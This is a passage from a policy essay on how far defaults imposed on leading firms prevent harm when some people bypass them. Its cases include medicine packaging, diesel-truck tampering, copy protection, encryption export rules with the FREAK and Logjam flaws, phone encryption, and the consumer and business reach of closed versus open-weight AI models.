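Since 1974, American rules have required most prescription pills to come in packaging that young children find hard to open. A toddler cannot look up how to open it or buy the pills elsewhere, so packaging that stops one toddler will stop most of them.

Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, estimated how many deaths the packaging prevented. He calculated the yearly rate at which American children under five died from accidentally swallowing these drugs from 1964 to 1992, then used a multivariate time-series regression, a statistical model that tries to separate the packaging's effect from other influences on the death rate. The study credited the packaging with a 45% fall in annual deaths and about 460 lives saved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996). That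 is about 24 children a year.

The rule applied to the whole country at once, so Rodgers had no unaffected states for comparison, unlike the researchers who studied age checks. If doctors became better at treating poisoning in the same years, some of the estimated effect of the packaging may be due to better treatment. Rodgers also worked for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency responsible for the rule. Still, a cap that a child can't open is an obvious way to prevent poisonings, and few other changes could plausibly account for so large a fall.

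Some adults bypass child-resistant packaging, usually for convenience. They ask the pharmacist for an ordinary cap or move their pills into something easier to open. CNN (2020) described a study of 4,496 calls to five American poison centers. In more than half of the cases where prescription pills poisoned a child under five, an adult had already taken the pills out of the packaging.

That sounds like a failure of premise 3, since people who bypassed the rule were behind most of the poisonings. But the better the packaging works, the larger their share will be. Suppose that 10% of pills are loose and that they account for 55% of poisonings. A loose pill would then be 11 times as likely to poison a child as a packaged one. If the packaging were perfect, loose pills would account for every poisoning that remained. (Packaging would not explain the whole difference, because adults also tend to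 leave loose pills within easy reach.)

Premise 3 and the last factor in the formula must therefore refer to the harm that people would cause if there were no rule. Households that now keep loose pills would probably have accounted for a modest share of poisonings before 1974, when every household's pills were easy to open. Their carelessness also mainly endangers children in their own homes, so it does not undo the protection of children in other homes.

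### Diesel pickups without emission controls

Some truck owners remove the emission controls to save on maintenance, get better mileage or gain power. This affects people nearby, who breathe the exhaust. The controls trap soot and reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to measure the extra pollution from diesel pickups with disabled emissions controls in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020). Its staff gathered sales records for the software that lets a large diesel pickup run without those controls. They counted each sale as one truck, because the sellers generally tie each copy to a single vehicle. They then multiplied the number of trucks by the extra pollution per mile and by the miles each truck would probably still travel.

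They found that more than 550,000 pickups had lost all their emission controls in about a decade, roughly 15% of the diesel pickups that originally had them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit more than 570,000 extra tons of NOx, about a ton each, and 5,000 extra tons of soot and other particles. Half the owners tampered with the controls when the truck was three years old or newer.

The agency warns that its figure does not cover all tampering in the country. The figure includes only products found in its investigations. It excludes trucks whose owners altered the engine software but kept the hardware, and 12 product lines for which the agency had no sales data. The true number is probably higher, although the agency extrapolated part of the total from incomplete records.

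When the agency tested trucks with all their controls removed, they emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx as before. The ratio over a truck's whole life is lower, because the truck runs clean until its owner alters it and because the agency used cautious figures for models it had not tested. It calculated that the altered pickups were equivalent to more than 9 million unaltered ones, or about 16 for each altered truck. For a fleet of 100 trucks, that ratio gives these totals:

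| What the owners do | Lifetime NOx (one unaltered truck = 1) |
|---|---|
| All 100 keep the controls | 100 |
| 85 keep them and 15 remove them | 325 |
| All 100 remove them | 1,600 |

The 15 altered trucks emit 240 of the 325 units, or almost three-quarters. They raise the total to more than three times the 100 units that would be emitted if everyone complied. An official who had expected full compliance would reasonably say that a small minority had wrecked the policy.

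Compared with having no controls at all, however, the policy did well. The fleet avoided 1,275 of the 1,500 units of pollution it could have avoided, or 85%. The 15% of owners who bypassed the rule canceled only 15% of the gain, because without the rule their trucks would have been no dirtier than anyone else's. With full coverage and retention of 0.85, entering the minority's 74% share of the remaining pollution in the formula would wrongly give 22% instead of 85%.

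The altered trucks are therefore a case of concentrated harm only once the rule is in place, but that concentration matters a great deal for the next rule. A modern diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, and an altered one emits 8 to 10 grams. Suppose that every truck complies and that regulators then halve the limit to 0.1 grams. If just over 1% of owners found the stricter equipment annoying enough to remove it, their trucks would cancel the entire improvement. As compliant trucks get cleaner, each further tightening of the limit reduces emissions less, and a small increase in the number of altered trucks can outweigh the reduction.

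A current dispute over heavy trucks involves similar arithmetic. These trucks need a fluid to clean NOx from their exhaust, and the engine loses power if the fluid runs out. In July, Wolfe (2026) reported in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* that the EPA had proposed to end these power cuts. The rule was still not final in mid-November, according to Clark (2026) in *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*. Environmental groups that oppose the change estimated in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that if 2% of heavy trucks ran without the fluid, total NOx from heavy vehicles would increase by up to 38% between 2027 and 2055. The 38% is the top of their range, and the 2% is an assumption, not a forecast.

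Concentrated harm undermines a default only if the people who cause the harm are also the ones who leave the default. Harm can also be concentrated in a group that a rule reaches easily. In *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026), a lung-health campaigner says that medium and heavy trucks make up 6% of American vehicles but produce 59% of the NOx from road traffic. A regulator can therefore cut most of that pollution by binding the few companies that build such trucks.

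### Who supplies the bypass

More than half a million pickup owners were too many for the EPA to pursue, so it concentrated on the businesses that made, sold and installed the products. By late 2020 it had resolved more than 70 civil cases covering over a million devices. Some suppliers were very large. *Trump Issues More Diesel Emissions Pardons* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the owner of a Louisiana company, Power Performance Enterprises, said it had tuned more than 175,000 vehicles. If all of them had been pickups of the kind the EPA counted, the company would have tuned almost a third of the pickups in the agency's total.

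The federal government has since stopped using criminal charges, its strongest penalty, against these suppliers. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to file no new charges over the sale of such devices and to drop pending cases, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. The department adopted a defense argument that tampering with this software is only a civil offense, although the EPA's career lawyers disagreed. A senior EPA official also ended the agency's criminal investigations of such tampering.

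President Trump has also pardoned people already convicted. On July 3 he pardoned 11 people, nine of them for Clean Air Act offenses involving trucks, according to Reuters' *Trump pardons 11, most for violating Clean Air Act* (2026). One ran a business that charged up to $4,500 per truck and took in $4.3 million over two years. In December Trump pardoned nine more people in diesel cases, along with Power Performance Enterprises.

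National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) points out that tampering is still illegal and can bring civil liability. Truck makers must still install the controls, so a buyer gets the same default as before. But supplying a way around the controls now carries less risk. The EPA's count ends before 2020, so it cannot show whether more owners have altered their trucks as a result. If the share rose from 15% to 20%, the fleet of 100 would emit 400 units of NOx instead of 325, an increase of 23%, even if manufacturers changed nothing.

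### One broken copy

Truck owners paid thousands of dollars for the software partly because they could not copy it from a friend. The sellers tied each copy to one vehicle, which was in effect copy protection for an illegal product. Makers of music and films want copy protection to do the same for them, but their products are much harder to tie to one buyer.

In 2002, Biddle and colleagues at Microsoft explained how a few people can defeat copy protection for everyone. They assumed that a few users will always manage to get any popular song or film in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link these people. If all of this is true, the protection has to fail only once, because after an expert gets one clean copy, everyone else copies that.

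In the worst copy-protection designs, known as "break once, break everywhere", whatever an expert learns from breaking one player works on all the others. DVD protection had this flaw, and the code that defeated it spread through websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, despite a law against developing such tools. A better design would stop a method that breaks one player from working on others. But it would not solve the larger problem, because one broken player is enough to produce an unprotected copy of a film.

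Suppose a million people want a film and one in 10,000 can break its copy protection. If these 100 experts kept their copies to themselves, the studio would lose at most 100 sales. Once they share them, the studio's loss depends on how many of the other 999,900 people look for a free copy. If 10% do, about 100,000 people get the film without paying, and hardly any of them have unusual skill or determination.

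Biddle and colleagues found a weak point in file sharing. On Gnutella, a large network of the time, a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files, while the majority only downloaded. Legal threats against the big suppliers appeared to work, and an earlier service, Napster, lost users as court orders shrank its library. The EPA's strategy of pursuing tuning companies is similar, except that a tuning company can't alter any more trucks once it closes, while copies of a file remain in other people's hands after the person who shared it gives up. Biddle and colleagues expected that even without large public networks, groups of friends would keep popular titles in circulation, because a handful of people can supply them.

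Defenders of copy protection can accept all this and reply that it only has to make paying easier than searching for a free copy, even if experts can still break it. A studio loses one sale for each free copy someone takes, so it can prosper with 100,000 people watching for free if most of the others buy. Lessig's point about locks works here in a way that it may not for burglary, because the customers whom copy protection deters were already half willing to pay.

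DVDs are the best evidence for this reply. Biddle and colleagues report that they "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", although their copy protection was already broken. This shows that the business survived the break, but not that the protection helped. In 2002 a film was a large file to download and a disc was cheap and convenient, so DVDs might have sold well without any protection. People also went on paying for songs after Apple removed copy protection from the music in its iTunes store in 2009. Convenience may have been the main reason people paid in both cases.

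The reply also holds only if a legal product gives people what they want. A film buyer and a file sharer end up with the same film, so a seller can win people back with a low price or a better service. Pornhub's visitors had no legal version of the site to return to in the states where it shut down. A convenient legal substitute will not satisfy someone who wants exactly what the law forbids.

### From 10% to 95%

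People of that kind are the ones whom the formula's last factor removes. With coverage of 0.8 and retention of 0.9, the share of harm that a default prevents depends on them as follows:

| Share of harm from committed bypassers | Share of harm the default prevents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 95% | 3.6% |

The same firms comply in every row, and the same share of use stays under the default, so a survey of users would show equal success in the first and last rows. Extending the rule to more suppliers would barely change the last row, so a government facing that kind of harm would do better to focus on the people responsible.

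Medicine packaging belongs near the top of the table, and so do the pickups if the share is measured against the pollution there would be without the rule. Many color copiers and printers detect banknotes and block attempts to copy them. This is an additive case, because the block stops many casual counterfeiters who might each have printed a few notes, while professionals use other equipment.

Controls on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs belong near the bottom. Most people who buy a cold medicine containing one of these chemicals are treating a cold, so nearly all the harm comes from the few buyers who supply drug makers.

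The harm from sexualized AI images of real people may mostly add up across many users, while a few people may cause most of the harm from biological or cyber attacks that use AI.

A harm belongs in the bottom row only if the few people who cause most of it would also leave the default. Suppose most violent criminals kept using an ordinary messaging app after it became easier to monitor, as Attorney General Barr assumed in the encryption dispute. The share of harm from committed bypassers would then be low, even though a tiny fraction of users caused all the harm. If the criminals left as soon as they learned of the change, that share would be close to 100%.

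People's willingness to bypass a rule can also change with the price. Some truck owners who would pay $4,500 to have their controls removed would presumably not pay $20,000. Shutting down suppliers can therefore raise the price and reduce the share of harm that committed bypassers cause. A free method that anyone can copy can increase the number of people who bypass the rule.

### When one event could be catastrophic

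The percentages in the table are averages. Averages work well for poisonings and exhaust because there are many cases and each adds little to the total, but they can be badly misleading when most of the possible harm would come from a single event.

Suppose that ordinary misuse of a product kills 100 people every year. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000, which adds an average of 100 deaths a year. A default that prevents 65% of the deaths from ordinary misuse, but does nothing about the disaster, would prevent about a third of all deaths over the long run. In 99 years out of 100, however, it would prevent 65% of that year's deaths, and in the remaining year it would prevent less than 1%. A given decade has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, so officials who judged the rule by its record would probably conclude that it was working very well.

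Greatly reducing the number of dangerous people can also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose that 100 people would each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of one another, and that a default permanently stops 65 of them. The expected number of disasters falls by 65%, and the chance of at least one within a year falls from 63% to 30%. Over ten years, however, the chance of at least one falls only from almost 100% to 97%. The reduction would be a great achievement if society could recover from each disaster, but if the first one did irreversible damage, the default would mostly have delayed it.

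This result depends on the risk already being high. If each of the 100 people had only a 0.01% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of one within ten years would fall from about 10% to 3.4%, a reduction of almost the full 65%. Defaults are therefore more useful against an unlikely catastrophe that few people could cause than against one that many people are actively attempting.

A low percentage can also mean a large benefit. Preventing 65% of a harm that kills 100 people saves 65 lives, while cutting the chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people by one percentage point saves 100 lives on average. A default that had even a slight effect on the people who might cause such a disaster could do more good than one that nearly eliminated a minor harm.

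It is hard to know whether the rule has that slight effect. Rodgers had 29 years of data on deaths, and the EPA had sales records and could test the trucks. For a disaster that has never happened, nobody can count the people who would have caused it or check how many of them kept the default. Any figure for the share of harm caused by people who bypass the rule has to come from a judgment about what they want, what they can do and how much trouble they would take.

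## How long a default lasts after the rule or the leader is gone

Rules that have already ended are a good test of premise 4, that a default's effect lasts after followers catch up with the leaders. One example is the American rules on exporting encryption, which Lessig used as evidence that governments can control software firms. In the 1990s, these rules weakened the encryption that most people received, although anyone who looked could get strong encryption for free. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many web servers still accepted the weakened encryption in 2015.

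### Keys of 40 bits and 128 bits

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. Someone without the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 128-bit key has 2^128. Searching for the longer key therefore takes 2^88 (about 310 trillion trillion) times as much work.

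In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). That computer could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but it would have needed about 13 trillion trillion years to try every 128-bit key. A billion computers, each a billion times faster, would still have needed 13 million years.

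The government classed encryption as a munition for export purposes, so a company normally needed the State Department's approval to sell it abroad. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software much more easily if its keys had only 40 bits. The council's committee found no analytical basis for that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. Officials wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption so that intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. They also used the approval process to learn what companies were building.

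Officials also tried to stop people from getting around the rules. To qualify for the easier treatment, software had to prevent users from altering its encryption. The government also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but let users add their own.

### Why Americans got the export version

Companies could sell any encryption they liked within the United States. Netscape offered its browser as a download and in a box. Foreigners could get the download, so Netscape kept that version's encryption weak enough to export. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, could use 128-bit keys. The National Research Council reported that far more Americans had the weak version because it was much easier to get.

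Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the council expected many would not.

Writing a second version of a program cost relatively little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. American technology companies also made about half their sales abroad, so many sold a single version that would pass the export review, which the council called a "lowest common denominator". California's exhaust limits had spread to other states for much the same reason, though with encryption it was the worse product that spread. The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the sale of encryption products within the United States.

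### Strong encryption that few people used

The National Research Council concluded that the rules had done a good deal to slow the use of encryption around the world. Critics said the rules were useless and cited as proof a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996.

Most encryption products in circulation did nothing else. People wanted encryption inside the browser or office program they already used, and very few foreign companies offered that. A government study that year found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any maker outside the United States. Downloadable programs came with little support, and businesses were reluctant to depend on them. American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so a rule that weakened their products affected most of the market.

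This is fairly good evidence that premise 4 holds while a rule is in force. Followers already offered stronger encryption than the leaders could freely export, but that did not bring strong encryption into general use.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally use the strongest kind. The council could not tell how much of the low use abroad came from the rules and how much from a general lack of interest in security, but it thought both had probably contributed.

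The rules also failed against some of intelligence agencies' most important targets. Major powers built their own encryption, which was unbreakable in practice, and no control on Netscape could affect that. Critics of such rules predict this pattern.

The National Research Council did not expect the effect to last. It argued that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge, and that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run. Foreign customers put up with weak encryption because American software was better in other ways. The council warned that as more of them came to need security, foreign companies would have a reason to build rival products, and the United States could lose both its lead in software and its influence over encryption. It advised the government to relax the controls gradually.

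### What was still there in 2015

Once the government relaxed the rules, browser makers could give everyone strong encryption, and the weak version disappeared as people updated their browsers. Web servers changed more slowly.

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s a server had to accept weak "export-grade" methods to serve people using the export version of a browser. By 2015 modern browsers never chose these methods, but many servers still accepted them. Two flaws published that year, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, let an attacker between a browser and a server force them to use export-grade encryption.

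FREAK relied on the export rules' 512-bit limit on public keys, not on the 40-bit keys. A browser can use a server's public key to agree on a secret before it sends any messages. To break a public key, an attacker has to find the two prime numbers that produce it when multiplied together, which is far easier than trying every 512-bit number. Researchers broke the key on the website of the National Security Agency (NSA) for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The export limits had been meant to help the NSA read other people's messages. The FBI's website for crime tips was also vulnerable, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015).

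Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day to see which servers would accept the weak method behind FREAK. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, did the same for Logjam with scans from March 2015. These are the shares that were vulnerable:

| Servers scanned | FREAK, March 3 | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam, before its publication |
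|---|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Secure servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | not reported |

Logjam also affected email. Among mail servers that used a common form of encryption, 14.8% were vulnerable, according to Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015).

None of these figures measures the number of victims. An attacker also had to intercept a connection, and FREAK also required a bug in the user's browser. Many browsers had one, including Internet Explorer and the versions of Safari and Chrome on Apple computers.

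Logjam exploited a flaw in the shared standard that browsers and servers follow, so it did not need a bug in the browser. It attacked a different way of agreeing on a secret, in which both sides do calculations with the same large prime number. Of the popular sites that accepted the export-grade version, 82% used the same 512-bit prime, which came with many versions of the Apache server software. Adrian and colleagues spent a week computing with that prime and could then break any connection that used it in about a minute. Because so many servers had kept the same built-in prime, attackers could reuse most of the work that they had once needed to repeat for each target.

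### Why nobody removed the old code

A server operator who removed an old encryption method risked cutting off customers with old browsers. Leaving it in seemed harmless, because modern browsers never requested it. Many operators had probably never made the decision, since the method came with their software. Adrian and colleagues describe the result as "technical debt", a programmers' term for old choices that keep causing trouble until someone fixes them.

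More than four-fifths of the at-risk servers with trusted certificates stopped accepting the weak method within about a week of FREAK becoming public, which suggests that the fix was easy. Their operators had had no legal reason to keep the method for some 15 years. A few hosting companies run a great many servers, which may explain much of the drop. Publicity alone did not persuade everyone, since the share of popular sites at risk fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

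People in the search experiment showed similar inertia when they gradually switched back from Bing to Google over months. But they saw the results of the Bing default with every search, whereas the operators had no such reminder until someone published an attack.

The lasting effect in this case was harmful. By 2015 the weak encryption was no longer anyone's normal default, so it gave intelligence agencies little of the routine access that the rules were designed to preserve. It mainly gave attackers a way to break in. The fact that a default lasts therefore doesn't show that it is good. A legislature that counts the lasting effects of a good rule as a benefit should also allow for the harm a bad rule may cause after its repeal.

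### Phones that encrypt themselves

In the next dispute, the leading firms had made strong encryption the default, and officials wanted them to weaken it. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, companies quickly expanded default encryption to distance themselves from the government's programs, according to the National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). With iOS 8 in 2014, Apple tied the encryption on its phones to the owner's passcode. Apple does not have the passcode, so it told police it would no longer extract data from these phones, even with a warrant, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Report on Smartphone Encryption and Public Safety* (2016).

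Officials in several countries proposed laws requiring companies to keep a way into encrypted data. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar counted 865 encryption products and offered the count as evidence that such laws would fail. They found that very few products from a similar 1999 survey still existed, but hundreds of others had appeared since. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other programmers continued developing its open code in France, Germany and Tanzania. A government that closes one product, or waits for its makers to lose interest, may therefore change little.

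They also answered Baker's point that criminals would need whatever system everyone else used. They wrote that a criminal could use an American product to talk to the rest of the world and a foreign one to talk to accomplices.

Prosecutors replied that many offenders never make such plans and use whatever their phone provides. Manhattan's district attorney, Cyrus Vance, had 423 lawfully seized Apple devices that his office could not open, according to Digital Trends' *NYC district attorney says smartphones should be ‘answerable to search warrants’*. Vance said that default encryption most affected investigations of everyday local crime, not terrorism. WGRZ reported a recorded call in which a prisoner told a friend that investigators could not open his phone if it ran iOS 8, which he said might be "another gift from God."

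The prisoner seems to have received strong encryption without looking for it, which supports Vance. But the call also shows that offenders learn what police can open. If Apple had restored access for police, that news would presumably have reached prisons, and some prisoners would have told their friends to use something else. As evidence, the 423 devices have the same limitation as Barr's example of the cartel on WhatsApp, since both show what suspects used when the default already protected them.

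Schneier and colleagues doubted that catching criminals too careless to switch would justify a law, because such people probably make other mistakes that lead police to them. The National Academies concluded that one could only speculate about what fraction of criminals would move to unbreakable encryption if companies had to provide access. The dispute about premise 3 had therefore produced no better estimate of that fraction by 2018 than it had by 1994.

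### Substitutes for police as well as suspects

In *Encryption Substitutes*, the law professor Andrew Keane Woods argued that both sides were paying too much attention to encryption. He starts from the point that neither police who want evidence nor people who want privacy much care how they get what they want. If one route closes, each side looks for another.

Police can often use records of who contacted whom and when, which companies generally do not encrypt. They can get data from other devices, as in a Connecticut murder case where the victim's fitness tracker contradicted her husband's account. They can also break into a phone themselves. The FBI went to court to make Apple help it open an iPhone after the 2015 San Bernardino attack, then dropped the request when it found another way in.

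People avoiding the police have substitutes too. They can store data in a country that does not cooperate with American investigators, use software that hides who is communicating, or switch to a foreign messaging service. Woods agrees with Schneier that foreign services would quickly replace weakened American ones.

Woods adds that some laws push people toward substitutes much more than others do. A ban on strong encryption in American products gives every criminal a reason to change products. A law that lets police hack a particular suspect's device with a warrant gives the suspect no obvious alternative, because a foreign app runs on the same phone. It also leaves the default intact for everyone else. This is a good reason to compare a rule on leading firms with measures aimed at individuals, especially if the harm is concentrated. Woods says less about the costs of hacking. For example,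 police who rely on a flaw in a phone have a reason not to report it to the maker. He also says it is an open empirical question whether these substitutes will keep working.

### The dispute since 2020

By 2020 some American officials were asking Congress to ban encryption that companies could not open for a warrant, but Congress did not do so. *Why New Calls to Subvert Commercial Encryption Are Unjustified* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, repeated the objections that critics had raised since the Clipper Chip.

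In early 2025 news organizations reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. In February Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most of what a customer stores with Apple so that even Apple cannot read it. Britain reportedly dropped its demand after American objections, but by October there were reports of a new order limited to British users. Because the feature was never the default, the people who lost most were those who had chosen it or might have.

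In 2026, 12 years after iOS 8, iPhones still encrypt their contents by default, and so do phones that run Google's Android. No law required this of either company, and powerful officials have opposed it throughout. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Third Report* complained that the companies had adopted their encryption policies for commercial reasons, but those reasons help to explain why the default has lasted. A phone maker that gave up encryption would have to tell its customers why their photographs and bank details had become less safe.

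### A default that ended with an update

The drone maker DJI had no comparable reason to keep its best-known restriction. For years its drones could not fly in certain areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an exemption. American law did not require this restriction, but it reached most hobby pilots because DJI had most of the American consumer market. In January 2025 the company replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot could dismiss. The change came through an update to its flight apps, so it also applied to drones that people already owned. Flying near an airport without permission was still illegal, but the drone no longer prevented it.

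### What makes a default last

Installed equipment can preserve a default for years. California's phone-lock law took effect slowly because it covered only new phones, and when a rule ends, its default also fades slowly because older equipment keeps it. But old equipment preserves a default only if nobody can easily change it remotely. The weak encryption survived on servers run by thousands of separate operators. DJI's drones were just as widely distributed, but one company could change how they all behaved.

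Shared standards make a default last longer because each participant has to stay compatible with the others. A website that drops an old encryption method may lose visitors who still depend on it, even if its own equipment is new. DJI could remove its restriction without making anyone's equipment incompatible, because a drone does not have to work with other drones to fly. Standards can also preserve a good default. Once almost every website supports strong encryption, a browser maker can refuse weak connections without losing many users. The major browsers did this after Logjam, when they began rejecting short keys.

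Users' expectations matter most when the leader is free to drop the default. People who rely on phone encryption or an anti-theft lock would notice if it disappeared and might buy a different phone. DJI's flight restrictions mainly protected people in aircraft and on the ground, who were not its customers. Some drone pilots found the restrictions a nuisance, so removing them was unlikely to cost the company sales.

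A restriction that users resent therefore has little to keep it in place once the law requiring it is gone. The leader can drop it in the next version, and customers will generally be pleased. While the law is in force, the restriction can last even though better alternatives exist. Weak encryption lasted this way in the 1990s, but that depended on the leading products being much more convenient than the alternatives. A follower can remove that advantage without any change in the law by making an unrestricted product just as convenient.

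## What AI users receive by default

A software company can often replace a closed AI model with an open-weight one by changing a line of code, but someone who opens an app to ask for a recipe has little reason even to find out which model is answering. Closed developers therefore still reach most consumers directly, though their share of business use appears to be falling fast. The coverage estimates below assume that one rule binds every closed developer and that all comply.

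### Consumers

By early December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. The two figures can't be added, because many people use both apps and a monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once.

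No comparable count exists for open-weight models, because their developers have no record of who runs the downloaded copies. Probably far fewer than a billion consumers run one. Running a capable model requires a powerful computer and some technical skill, which ChatGPT does not. Most ChatGPT users would not save money by switching either, because only about 100 million of them pay for it.

Consumers can still end up with an open-weight model without looking for one. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, runs a free chat service, and many other apps use a model that the app's maker selected and doesn't show to customers. Coverage is therefore high among people who pick a well-known assistant by name, but much less certain for AI inside other products.

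### Businesses and developers

The best public figures on business use come from gateways, services that pass requests from a customer's software to whichever AI model the customer has picked. They measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On the gateway run by Vercel, an American software company, open-weight models went from a small share of tokens to a large majority within about six months:

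| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| Reported in October | over 70% | not given |

The figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the October figure comes from heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

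OpenRouter, another gateway, shows a similar pattern. In the week of October 5 to 11, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens there and American models processed 19 trillion (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). Not every Chinese model is open-weight, and the two figures don't account for 66 trillion of that week's 172 trillion tokens.

Gateway customers are a poor sample of all businesses, however. A company that is content with OpenAI can buy from it directly, so gateways attract customers who want to compare models and switch between them. Gateways are also small compared with Google's own service, through which other companies' software was sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the autumn, according to Rijo. That is about 320 trillion a week, nearly twice what OpenRouter handled for all developers in the October week.

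Token counts also don't measure how many people use a model. By November, 79% of OpenRouter's tokens came from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent may reread its own work hundreds of times before it finishes, so one programmer can use more tokens than many people chatting. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June, but only about one in eight enterprise customers ran one in a live product, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

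The data also miss some open-weight use. Vercel counts only four developers as open-weight, all of them Chinese, and leaves out Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. No gateway records use by companies that download a model and run it on their own servers.

Spending may be a better guide than tokens to where the most demanding work goes. In July, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, received 65% of the spending on Vercel's gateway but handled only 30% of the tokens, because its tokens cost on average more than four times as much as other developers' tokens. If a kind of misuse needs the best available model, a rule on developers of closed models would reach more of that misuse than their token share suggests. That extra reach may be shrinking too, because most of July's growth in spending on open-weight models came from two new ones, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost over eleven times as much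 per token as DeepSeek's models and took on work that closed models used to do.

Premise 2 looks weak among these customers whatever the true coverage is. Of the thousands of teams that used Vercel's gateway heavily in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their use to different models. In one case, the government suspended a leading model, Claude Fable 5, for three weeks under an export-control order. When the model returned on July 1, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. Few of the earlier teams seem to have been waiting for it, though Vercel does not report where they went, and some may have stopped needing the model.

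### Chinese models inside American products

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation found that startups and large corporations were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models.

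The committees examined three companies in detail. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of these models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This became public only after an outside programmer recognized the Moonshot model.

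Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can therefore reveal little about how widely companies use the models. The committees' one broader measure was that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year. Like the survey of encryption products, a download count is a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model many times, or test it once and drop it. The chairs also chose their three companies as illustrations and were arguing for restrictions on Chinese AI, so their report, though good evidence of why firms switch, is weak evidence of how many have.

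The businesses wanted lower bills and a model they could adapt. None of the reported reasons involves a wish to escape safeguards, and whatever refusals the closed developer had built in disappeared as a side effect. This differs from the age checks, where people left Pornhub because of the restriction itself. A consumer can also lose a default through a decision by a company's engineers, which could not happen to banks' customers.

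The harm that follows depends on the product, and coverage measured by tokens doesn't reflect that difference. An Airbnb assistant that helps guests rebook a stay gives them little opportunity to misuse it, and Airbnb has a strong incentive to keep it polite. Millions of its tokens could move to an open-weight model with almost no effect on safety. A coding tool is more concerning because it can do a wide range of work, including helping someone break into a computer.

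The companies could also switch back. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system might take six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairs proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and asking suppliers for an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. These rules would bind the buyers, whom American law can reach more easily than a developer in Beijing.

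### Grok and the photographs on X

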